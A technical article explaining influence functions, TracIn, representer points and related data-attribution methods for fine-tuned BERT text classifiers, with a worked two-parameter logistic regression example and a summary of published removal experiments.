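# Influence functions and per-example Fisher decompositions for fine-tuned transformer text classifiers

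## Fine-tuned text classifiers and their per-example gradients

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for a comment. A common way to build one is to take a neural network already trained on billions of words of unlabelled text and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on labelled examples. The resulting classifier is usually accurate but hard to explain, because each prediction is computed from a hundred million or more numbers, hardly any of which has a clear meaning.

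Influence functions and per-example Fisher decompositions are two ways of explaining a fine-tuned text classifier's predictions. An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training example had counted for more or less during training. A Fisher decomposition looks for a limited set of factors inside the model that many examples share. Both methods start from the gradient of the model's output on a single example. Much of their difficulty with text comes from the form this gradient takes when the input is a string of words.

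### From text to class probabilities

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model that this family of classifiers follows. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole, while "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash marks show that the fragment continues a word. Each token's number selects one row of the embedding table, a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models, a row holds 768 values. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, put the table at 23 million parameters, about a fifth of the model's 110 million.

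The lookup is a discrete step. Unlike the brightness values an image classifier takes in, a token number cannot be changed slightly, because neighbouring numbers may belong to unrelated words. The classifier's output can therefore be differentiated with respect to the vectors the lookup returns, but not with respect to the token numbers.

The model adds two vectors to each row, one for the token's position and one that marks whether the token belongs to the first or second sentence of the input. The sums then pass through twelve transformer layers. In each layer, self-attention replaces the vector at each position with a weighted mixture of transformed vectors from every position in the input, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After a few layers, the vector for "not" depends on the surrounding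 words as well as on the word itself.

The classification itself happens at one position. The tokenizer places a special classification token in front of every text, and its final vector $c$, again 768 values, serves as a summary of the whole input. A last matrix $W$, the head, has one row per class. It turns $c$ into one score per class, $z = Wc$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

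$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

### What fine-tuning and LoRA change

Before fine-tuning, BERT learns to fill in masked tokens and to predict whether one passage follows another, on a corpus of about 3.3 billion words. Fine-tuning adds the head, which has 3 × 768 = 2,304 parameters for a three-class task, and then updates all the parameters in the head, the twelve layers and the embedding table. For the benchmark tasks, Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the labelled data with small learning rates, and report that each of their results takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU.

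Fine-tuning starts with pretrained values for nearly all the parameters. The labelled examples played no part in setting those values, so tracing a prediction to the fine-tuning data can account for only part of the model. The outcome also varies from run to run, because the head starts at random and the data come in random order. Results for the larger BERT model on small datasets varied so much that Devlin and colleagues ran several restarts and kept the one that did best on held-out data.

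Some researchers fine-tune only part of the model. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) froze the first eight of BERT-base's twelve layers because influence functions take a lot of computation, and training fewer parameters reduces it.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, goes further. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze every pre-trained weight matrix $W_0$ and add to some of them a product of two thin matrices, so that a layer computes

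$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has 768 rows and 768 columns and the rank is 8, then $B$ is 768 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 768, which gives 12,288 trainable parameters and 589,824 frozen ones. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the pre-trained model. On RoBERTa-base, a retrained relative of BERT, LoRA trained 0.3 million parameters, while full fine-tuning trained 125 million. LoRA's accuracy on MNLI, a sentence-pair task described below, was 87.5%, compared with 87.6% for full fine-tuning. LoRA was slightly more accurate on sentiment (95.1% against 94.8%) and about a point less accurate on duplicate questions (90.8% against 91.9%).

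Hu and colleagues adapt only the attention matrices, so the embedding table keeps its pre-trained values, and a gradient restricted to the trained parameters has no entries for individual words. The gradient for $A$ contains $B$ as a factor, and $B$ starts at zero. At the first step, the gradient for $A$ is therefore zero for every example, and only the gradient for $B$ carries information.

### The tasks

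Six tasks recur in this literature. Three of them (SST-2, QQP and MNLI) are among the nine English tasks in the *GLUE* benchmark (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which uses sentences from ten genres, including telephone calls and travel guides. MNLI was modelled on SNLI, a dataset built from photo captions and introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) introduced the four-topic version of AG News. The toxicity data are Wikipedia comments from a Kaggle competition, and Hugging Face's *JigsawToxicityPred* documents them.

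| Task | Input | Labels | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | a sentence from a film review | positive, negative | 67,000 |
| MNLI | a premise and a hypothesis, ten genres | entailment, neutral, contradiction | 393,000 |
| SNLI | a premise and a hypothesis, photo captions | entailment, neutral, contradiction | 550,000 |
| QQP | two questions from the website Quora | duplicate or not | 364,000 |
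| AG News | title and description of a news item | world, sports, business, science and technology | 120,000 |
| Toxicity | a Wikipedia comment | toxic or not | 160,000 |

MNLI and SNLI label a hypothesis as entailment if it must be true when the premise is true, contradiction if it cannot be true, and neutral if it could be true or false. For example, a caption about several males in a soccer game entails that some men are playing a sport.

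Some of the labels are wrong, which matters for any method that attributes predictions to training examples. Williams and colleagues asked four further annotators to label each development and test pair. The majority label differed from the original author's in 5.6% of cases, and in another 1.8% no label won three of the five votes. Nobody relabelled the training pairs this way. If their quality is similar, roughly one in eighteen has a label that most readers would reject. The toxicity data have a different weakness. Hugging Face warns that a comment containing swear words is likely to be classified as toxic whatever its tone.

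### Per-example gradients

The vector $\theta$ contains all the model's parameters, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to label $y$ on text $x$. The loss on one labelled example is $\ell = -\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is zero when the model gives the correct label probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The per-example gradient, $\nabla_\theta \ell$, is the vector of derivatives of this loss with respect to every parameter. For BERT-base it has 110 million entries. Raising a parameter slightly would increase the loss on this example if its entry is positive and reduce it if its entry is negative.

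Ordinary training needs only the gradient of the average loss over a batch, which combines the examples' contributions. *Auto-Vectorizing TensorFlow Graphs* (2019) defines per-example gradients as the usual gradients with these contributions kept separate. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (2015) describes the naive way to compute them, which is to run back-propagation (the standard procedure for computing gradients, from the output back to the input) once for each example, with a batch size of one.

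For the head the gradient has a simple closed form, which *CAPSkip* (2026) uses:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = (p - t)\, c^{\top}$$

Here $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $t$ is the target, with a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The head gradient is the model's error, $p - t$, multiplied by the text's summary vector, so two examples have similar head gradients when the model makes similar errors on similar summaries. Back-propagation also carries this error through all the earlier layers, so an example that the model already classifies correctly with near certainty has a gradient close to zero everywhere.

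Inside the network a weight matrix acts on every token position, and its gradient is a sum over positions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, a software library for tracing model outputs to training data, write it as

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

where $a_t$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that leaves it. The sum need not be carried out in order to store the gradient or to compare it with another. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a text of 128 tokens, the two lists of vectors take up 196,608 numbers, a third of the full matrix, and the inner product of two gradients follows directly from the inner products of their parts. The saving disappears for texts longer than 384 tokens. Some such economy is necessary, because a full BERT-base gradient at four bytes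 per entry fills 440 megabytes, and a set of them for SST-2 would fill about 30 terabytes. With LoRA the problem shrinks at the source: *Traceprop* (2026) forms per-example gradients only for the small added matrices.

Papers differ in which log-probability they differentiate. The loss on a training example uses its given label. For the example whose prediction they want to explain, Han and colleagues use the label the model predicted, even if it is wrong. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, take the gradient of $\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for every possible label $y$ and weight each by the label's probability. The gradients for the predicted and true labels are the same when the model is right but can point in very different directions when it is wrong.

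### A classifier small enough to solve by hand

The arithmetic is easier to follow on a model with two parameters. Suppose that the training data are eight one-word reviews. "Good" occurs in four of them, three with a positive label and one with a negative label. "Dull" occurs in the other four, three negative and one positive. The model is logistic regression with one weight per word and no intercept, so that

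$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{good}) = \sigma(w_{\text{good}}), \qquad \sigma(w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}}$$

and likewise for "dull". The derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. It follows that a positive "good" review, with loss $-\ln \sigma(w)$, has the derivative $\sigma(w) - 1$, and a negative one, with loss $-\ln(1 - \sigma(w))$, has the derivative $\sigma(w)$. This is the head formula again, prediction minus target, with a feature that equals 1 when the word is present.

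Training stops where the derivatives sum to zero:

$$3\,(\sigma - 1) + \sigma = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma = \tfrac{3}{4} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_{\text{good}} = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

For "dull" the counts are reversed, so $\sigma = \tfrac{1}{4}$ and $w_{\text{dull}} = -\ln 3$. The fitted probabilities are just the label frequencies. The per-example gradients at these weights are as follows.

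| Review | Label | Copies | P(positive) | Loss | Gradient for (good, dull) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | positive | 3 | 0.75 | 0.29 | (−0.25, 0) |
| good | negative | 1 | 0.75 | 1.39 | (+0.75, 0) |
| dull | negative | 3 | 0.25 | 0.29 | (0, +0.25) |
| dull | positive | 1 | 0.25 | 1.39 | (0, −0.75) |

The one negative "good" review has a gradient three times as large as that of each positive one, so the four sum to zero: 3 × (−0.25) + 0.75 = 0. An example has a large gradient when the model gives its label a low probability, which tends to happen with mislabelled examples. In BERT, too, a row of the embedding table has a non-zero gradient only if its token occurs in the text. But BERT's gradients generally don't sum exactly to zero, because fine-tuning stops after a few passes over the data.

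A loss gradient depends on the label. To measure how far a change in the parameters moves the model's predictions, without regard to any label, one compares the whole distribution before and after. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the weight for "good" is set to zero, the prediction moves from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.5, 0.5), and the divergence is 0.75 ln 1.5 + 0.25 ln 0.5 ≈ 0.13. In the opposite direction it is 0.14, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The figure of 0.13 holds for the positive and the negative "good" review alike, although their loss gradients have opposite signs. The per-example Fisher matrix, on which the decompositions operate, approximates this divergence for small changes to the parameters.

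### Three questions

Researchers have used per-example gradients to find which training example mattered for a prediction, which word in that example mattered, and which factors many examples share. In the toy model, the first question is which of the eight reviews pushed the probability of "good" up to 0.75 and which held it down. Han and colleagues ask this question about BERT's predictions. They contrast their approach with the more familiar saliency map, which highlights words in the text being classified. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), also lists the two as separate kinds of explanation. Han and colleagues argue that highlighting suits sentiment, where single words often determine the label, much better than inference between sentences, where the label depends on how several words combine.

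When each review is a single word, finding an influential review also identifies the influential word. A real training text has dozens of words, most of them irrelevant to any given prediction, so Yeh and colleagues divide the text's influence among its words.

The search for common factors starts from a collection of examples rather than a single prediction. In the toy model, the table shows that the gradients of all "good" reviews lie along one axis and those of all "dull" reviews along the other, so two factors account for all of these gradients. In a language model the axes are unknown, and one prediction may involve several factors. Matena and Raffel recover such factors from the data without naming them in advance. They left methods that trace predictions to training data out of their experimental comparison because those methods explain behaviour through training examples rather than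 abstract factors.

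## The influence of one training example on one prediction

The direct way to measure how much a training example affected a prediction is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the two predictions. Doing this for every example in SST-2 would take 67,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the result of each run from the model already trained. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s on very small problems; one well-known 1980 paper used 24 examples and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks.

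### From a change of weight to a change of loss

Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$ over $n$ examples. Suppose that one example, number $m$, gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum then moves to

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon\, \ell_m(\theta)$$

Every example already has weight $1/n$ in the average, so setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ deletes the example. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

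$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla \ell_m(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero as well. At $\epsilon = 0$ that gives

$$H\, \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + g_m = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} g_m$$

Here $g_m$ is the per-example gradient $\nabla \ell_m(\hat\theta)$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. The chain rule carries the movement of the parameters over to the loss on a test example:

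$$\frac{d\ell_{\text{test}}}{d\epsilon} = g_{\text{test}}^\top \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -\,g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_m$$

The gradient $g_m$ is the push that the example exerts on the parameters. The Hessian determines how far that push moves them, which is less in directions where the average loss rises steeply. The test gradient then converts the movement into a change in test loss.

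The influence score in this report is the same product without the minus sign:

$$I(m, \text{test}) = g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_m$$

If an example's score $I$ is positive, giving the example more weight would lower the test loss, and removing it would raise the loss by about $I/n$. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls an example with a positive score a proponent of the prediction and one with a negative score an opponent.

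Papers differ on the sign. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, so a positive score marks a harmful example. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) defines influence by removing an example and arrives at the convention used here. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also starts from removal but allows other measurements in place of the test loss. If the measurement is the margin by which the correct class wins, a positive score means that removal widens the margin, so the example is an opponent. In their 2022 paper on language data, Yeh and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the formula but still call examples with positive scores proponents. Checking the sign of an example's influence on its own loss, $g_m^\top H^{-1} g_m$, settles most such cases. It should be positive because an example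 supports its own label.

### The eight reviews again

In the toy model, let the test example be a positive "good" review, with loss 0.288 and gradient −0.25 along the "good" axis. Each of the four "good" training reviews adds $\sigma(1-\sigma) = 0.1875$ to the curvature along that axis, and the "dull" reviews add nothing. The Hessian entry for "good" is therefore 4 × 0.1875 / 8 = 0.09375. A positive "good" training review has a score of (−0.25)(−0.25) / 0.09375 = 0.667, and the negative "good" review has a score of (−0.25)(0.75) / 0.09375 = −2.

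| Removed review | Score | Predicted change in test loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, positive | 0.667 | +0.083 | +0.118 |
| good, negative | −2 | −0.25 | −0.288 |
| dull, either label | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refitting the model gives the true values. Without one positive review, two of the three remaining "good" reviews are positive, so the probability falls to 2/3 and the loss rises to 0.405. If the negative review is removed instead, all the remaining "good" reviews are positive and no finite weight minimises the loss, so the weight for "good" grows without limit and the test loss approaches zero.

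The predictions fall short because the score is a derivative, exact only for an infinitesimal change of weight, and here the deletion removes a quarter of the evidence about "good". The Hessian also still includes the deleted review. Recomputing it from the other three reviews gives 0.0703 and raises the first prediction from 0.083 to 0.111, which closes most of the gap. For the negative review, the same correction overshoots to −0.333, which is impossible because the loss is only 0.288 and cannot fall below zero. With a thousand copies of every review, the prediction is almost exact. The predicted change for one positive review is 0.00008333, and the true change is 0.00008336.

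The badly fitted negative review has three times the influence of each positive one because its gradient is longer. Koh and Liang point out that in logistic regression in general, examples with a high training loss can dominate the parameters.

Every "dull" review has exactly zero influence on the prediction for "good". Its gradient lies on the other axis, and the Hessian doesn't link the two axes because no review contains both words. Adding a single training review that reads "good but dull" would link them, and the "dull" reviews would then influence the prediction even though their gradients would still be orthogonal to the test gradient.

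### The first tests on images

Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits and picked a test image that it misclassified. They then retrained the model 500 times, each time leaving out a different one of the 500 training images with the largest influence scores. The predicted changes in the test image's loss closely matched the actual changes.

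They then tried a small convolutional network, for which the derivation doesn't strictly hold. After 500,000 steps it had not converged, and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues. For the 100 most influential images, predicted and actual changes still correlated at 0.86. This is encouraging but modest evidence, because the network had 2,616 parameters, about one forty-thousandth as many as BERT-base, and was trained on a tenth of the training set. The retraining also started from the trained parameters and ran for 30,000 steps, so it left out most of the randomness of training from scratch.

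A third test used a linear support vector machine, whose loss has a kink where the second derivative doesn't exist. Scores computed with the kink considerably overestimated the changes. When Koh and Liang smoothed the kink for the influence calculation only, the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes measured by retraining.

Two models can rely on different training data to make the same prediction. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, with 900 photographs of each animal. One was a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which compares images by pixel distance. The other was Inception v3, a large pre-trained network, with everything frozen except the top layer. Both classified a certain picture of a fish correctly. In the support vector machine, training images farther from that picture in pixel distance had less influence, and nearby fish mostly helped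 the prediction while nearby dogs mostly hurt it. In Inception, images of either animal could help or hurt, and some of the most helpful were dogs.

The same mathematics gives the effect of altering a training input. Koh and Liang used it to attack an Inception classifier that classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For 335 of those 591 images (57%), an invisible change to one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip the prediction. Changing two training images flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one.

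Koh and Liang also trained a logistic regression to predict hospital readmission for diabetic patients. They removed all but four of the children from the 20,000 training records, and three of those four had been readmitted. The model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient, although 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a child. Another experiment trained a spam filter on the word counts of 4,147 emails, a tenth of them with flipped labels. Checking the emails in order of their influence on their own loss found the flipped labels faster than checking them in order of their loss.

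### When training stops short of a minimum

The derivation assumes that the average loss is strictly convex, so that it has one minimum and $H$ has an inverse, and that training has reached that minimum. A fine-tuned BERT meets neither condition, because training stops before reaching a minimum and the loss has no curvature in some directions of parameter space. For example, changing the embedding row of a token that never occurs in the fine-tuning data does not change the loss on any training example, so the corresponding part of the Hessian is zero.

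The usual remedy is damping, which replaces $H$ by $H + \lambda I$ for some small positive $\lambda$. This adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, which makes little difference where the curvature is large but raises it to about $\lambda$ where it is near zero. In the toy model, $\lambda = 0.01$ lowers the predicted effect of a positive "good" review from 0.083 to 0.075, and $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers it to 0.040. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore matters, but there is no natural value for it. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for their convolutional network, and *Concept Influence* (2026), which applies influence functions to fine-tuned language models, uses 0.001.

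Damping alone isn't enough if the Hessian has large negative eigenvalues, so most recent work also replaces $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that $G$ leaves out the part of the Hessian that can be negative. For classifiers of this kind, $G$ equals the average Fisher matrix.

With these replacements the formula always gives a number, but the number no longer answers the question about deletion and retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out which question it does answer. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped. For a softmax classifier, the damped score describes how the solution of the following problem moves as $\epsilon$ leaves zero:

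$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta^s}(\cdot \mid x_i) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)\big) + \epsilon\, \ell_m(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

The first term keeps the predictions on all training texts close to their current values, and the last does the same for the parameters. Within those limits, the model fits example $m$ slightly better or worse. Grosse and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function. It exists for any network at any stage of training, but it concerns small adjustments to the finished model. If an example changed the course of training early on, this score can miss that effect.

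### Computing with a matrix too large to store

The Hessian of BERT-base would have about 12 quadrillion entries and fill 48 petabytes, so nobody computes it. The score requires only the vector $s = H^{-1} g_{\text{test}}$, which can be found using products of the Hessian with vectors. Each product takes about as long to compute as a gradient and doesn't require storing the matrix. Once $s$ is known, scoring each training example takes one gradient and one inner product.

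Conjugate gradients, a standard method for large linear systems, finds $s$ by minimising $\tfrac12 v^\top H v - g_{\text{test}}^\top v$ over $v$. Each step computes the product $Hv$, which requires a pass over the whole training set. Estimating $Hv$ from a small random batch would take less compute, but Wang and colleagues note that conjugate gradients works poorly with the noise this introduces.

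LiSSA, which Koh and Liang adopted for large datasets, does work with random batches. It starts from $r_0 = g_{\text{test}}$ and repeats

$$r_j = g_{\text{test}} + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde G + \lambda I)\big)\, r_{j-1}$$

where $\tilde G$ is an estimate of the curvature from a fresh batch and $\alpha$ is a step size. This is the matrix version of the geometric series $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$, and $\alpha r_j$ approaches the vector sought. The toy model shows where the cost lies. With curvature 0.09375 and $\alpha = 10$, two terms of the series already give 99.6% of the answer. A direction with a hundredth of that curvature needs nearly 500 terms to reach 99%, and a larger $\alpha$ is no way out, because above about 10.7 the method stops being safe for the steep direction. Neural networks have curvatures that differ by far more than a factor of a hundred, and LiSSA can need thousands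 of steps. Stopping early acts as extra, unintended damping of the flat directions. Wang and colleagues found those directions essential for good influence estimates.

K-FAC avoids the iteration by assuming a structure for $G$. It treats the layers as unrelated, so that $G$ splits into one block per weight matrix. For a 768-by-768 matrix the block would still have 348 billion entries. K-FAC approximates it by a Kronecker product $A \otimes S$, in which $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$ for the vectors $a$ entering the layer and $S$ the average of $ss^\top$ for the gradients $s$ with respect to the vectors leaving it. Each factor is only 768 by 768. If $V$ is the part of the test gradient that belongs to this layer, arranged as a matrix, then the inverse acts on it as

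$$(A \otimes S)^{-1}: \quad V \mapsto S^{-1} V A^{-1}$$

The price is the assumption that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of its output gradients.

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each of them in one more pass over the data. Damping then adds $\lambda$ to each measured value. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster. The correction may matter little, since Sindlinger and colleagues found that scores with and without it had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 in GPT-2-type models. Their factors cover linear layers and leave out the token embedding, which is a substantial omission for a text classifier.

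EK-FAC's assumptions stay wrong however much data it sees, so more iterations don't make it more exact. Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, therefore uses EK-FAC to speed up LiSSA's recursion rather than replace it, and needs hundreds of steps. They retrained models on random subsets of the data and measured how well the influence scores predicted the ranking of the outcomes. On a convolutional network, the rank correlation was 0.6 for ASTRA, with scores averaged over several trained models, and 0.25 for EK-FAC. The poor reputation of influence functions is therefore partly due to the approximations used to compute them.

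### Scores that do without the Hessian

The simplest alternative drops the Hessian and uses the gradient dot product, $g_{\text{test}}^\top g_m$. In the toy model the Hessian is a single number, so dropping it doesn't change the ranking of the "good" reviews. With many parameters, the dot product can be badly wrong. Koh and Liang tried it on a logistic regression that separates images of ones from sevens. Because pixel values are never negative, every training image with the test image's label came out as helpful and every other as harmful, even though many training sevens were actually harmful to the test seven.

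TracIn, by Pruthi and colleagues, reaches the dot product from another direction. It credits each example with the fall in test loss during the training steps that used it. If a step uses example $m$ alone and moves the parameters by $-\eta g_m$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the test loss falls by roughly $\eta\, g_{\text{test}}^\top g_m$. Replaying all the steps is impractical, so the working version sums over a few saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$:

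$$\text{TracIn}(m, \text{test}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\, g_{\text{test}}(\theta_k)^\top g_m(\theta_k)$$

TracIn divides the change in loss over training among the training examples, while influence functions estimate the effect of deleting an example. If the toy model starts with both weights at zero, its test loss falls from 0.693 to 0.288, and the ideal TracIn scores of all eight reviews add up to that fall of 0.405. The influence scores add up to zero (3 × 0.667 − 2) because the training gradients add up to zero at any minimum. Deleting one of many near-copies hardly changes the model, so each copy has little influence, but TracIn still assigns credit to every copy.

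Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn on the CIFAR-10 image dataset after mislabeling a tenth of the training images. When they ranked the images by each one's TracIn score on itself, the first fifth of the list contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images. With influence functions, the first fifth contained less than half. All the methods in this comparison used only the last layer, and the experiment tested how well they detect wrong labels, not how well they predict the effect of removing an example.

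The derivation assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Pruthi and colleagues extend the formula to batches and concede that it should change for optimisers such as Adam, the usual choice for BERT.

Representer points split up a class score instead of a loss. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, add a penalty $\mu\lVert W\rVert^2$ on the head and train the head until its gradient is zero. The head is then a weighted sum of the training examples' summary vectors, and the score of class $k$ on a test example splits exactly into one term per training example:

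$$z_k = \sum_m \alpha_{mk}\; c_m^\top c_{\text{test}}, \qquad \alpha_{mk} = \frac{t_{mk} - p_{mk}}{2\mu n}$$

The weight $\alpha_{mk}$ is positive for training examples labelled $k$ and negative for all others. The negative terms can help explain errors. When the model misclassified an antelope as a deer, the strongest negative terms came from training photographs that showed antelopes with other animals but were labelled as the other animal. The method does not measure influence through the layers below the head, and the penalty makes the explained model slightly different from the original.

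Bayesian influence functions estimate influence by sampling parameters instead of inverting a Hessian. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from the trained parameters and take noisy gradient steps, with a quadratic penalty of strength $\gamma$ pulling the parameters back, and record the loss on each example along the way. If the losses on a training example and a test example rise and fall together, the training example is a proponent. The score is the covariance of the two losses (with a minus sign in Kreer and colleagues' convention), and its leading term near a minimum is the damped influence function, with $\gamma$ as the damping. For a positive "good" review without damping, that term is 0.083, as before. On CIFAR-10 the method predicted retraining results about as well as EK-FAC. On a small fine-tuned language model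 it did worse, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling.

### Loss terms and a similarity term

In 2022 Yeh and colleagues pointed out that influence functions, TracIn and representer points share one form: how badly the model does on each example, multiplied by how similar the two examples look to it. The chain rule shows why. A per-example gradient is $g_m = J_m^\top (p_m - t_m)$, where $p_m - t_m$ is the model's error and $J_m$ contains the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the parameters. Hence

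$$g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_m = (p_{\text{test}} - t_{\text{test}})^\top \left[ J_{\text{test}} H^{-1} J_m^\top \right] (p_m - t_m)$$

In the toy model, the test review and a positive "good" review both have an error of −0.25, and the bracket is 1/0.09375 = 10.67. Multiplying the two errors by the bracket gives 0.667 again. If we consider only the head's parameters and omit the Hessian, the bracket becomes the inner product of the two summary vectors.

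| Score | Loss terms | Similarity term |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | errors on both examples | $J_{\text{test}} H^{-1} J_m^\top$ |
| Gradient dot product | errors on both examples | $J_{\text{test}} J_m^\top$ |
| TracIn | errors on both, at each checkpoint | $J_{\text{test}} J_m^\top$, at each checkpoint |
| Representer points | error on the training example | $c_m^\top c_{\text{test}}$ |
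| Bayesian influence | errors on both, in the leading term | $J_{\text{test}} (H + \gamma I)^{-1} J_m^\top$, in the leading term |

A training example's loss term affects its score for every prediction, so a mislabelled text can rank near the top for many largely unrelated test texts. Pruthi and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied TracIn to a classifier of Wikipedia articles, and they removed misclassified training examples from the lists before reading them. The remaining examples were informative. For an article about a Spanish prime minister, correctly labelled as an office holder, the top opponents were articles labelled "artist" about people with some connection to politics.

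Sindlinger and colleagues address the same problem by dividing each gradient by its length, which turns the inner product into a cosine. In the toy model, the cosine is 1 for each positive "good" review and −1 for the negative one. This keeps badly fitted examples from dominating the others, but it also removes real differences in the size of their influence, since deleting the negative review changes the test loss more than twice as much as deleting a positive one.

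## Influence functions applied to BERT classifiers

In 2020, Han and colleagues were the first to evaluate influence functions broadly on BERT classifiers, using SST-2 for sentiment and MNLI for natural language inference. They kept Koh and Liang's formula but changed the model and the data, mostly to make the computation feasible.

### Making BERT small enough

Han and colleagues froze the embedding table and the first eight layers, which left about 28 million parameters to fine-tune. They also cut each training set to 10,000 examples and merged MNLI's neutral and contradiction labels into a single non-entailment label. The resulting models correctly classified 89.6% of the SST-2 development sentences and 84.6% of the MNLI development pairs. Because the embedding table was frozen, the influence scores leave out any effect a training example would have by changing the word vectors.

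Han and colleagues damped the Hessian with $\lambda = 0.003$ so that LiSSA would converge in a reasonable time. They ran 2,500 steps on batches of eight examples with a scaling factor of 10,000, equivalent to a step size of $\alpha = 0.0001$ in LiSSA's recursion. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, 2,500 steps of this size can multiply the gradient by at most 0.25, while the exact inverse would multiply it by 100 for a curvature of 0.01. These directions therefore behave as if $\lambda$ were at least 4, and their contribution to the influence score is little more than a gradient dot product.

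Scoring the 10,000 training examples for one test input took about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card. Han and colleagues explained the predictions for 50 film-review sentences and 30 inference pairs.

### Deleting the highest-ranked examples

The derivation of influence functions doesn't cover a network like BERT, so Han and colleagues checked the scores with a removal test. For each test input, they deleted a tenth of the training set, retrained the model and recorded the change in its confidence in the original prediction. In separate runs, they removed the strongest proponents, the strongest opponents, the examples with scores nearest zero and a random tenth, using five random seeds.

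| Deleted tenth | Change in confidence, sentiment | Change in confidence, inference |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest proponents | −6.0% (± 1.1) | −11.6% (± 2.1) |
| Strongest opponents | +0.2% (± 0.5) | +2.0% (± 1.4) |
| Scores nearest zero | −1.3% (± 0.5) | +1.0% (± 1.0) |
| Random | −1.7% (± 0.5) | +0.1% (± 1.1) |

Deleting proponents lowered confidence far more than deleting random examples did. Deleting opponents had a weak effect. It left confidence almost unchanged on sentiment, and the 2.0% rise on inference is hard to distinguish from the effect of deleting random examples, given the spread between seeds. This may be partly because a classifier that is already confident has little room to become more so.

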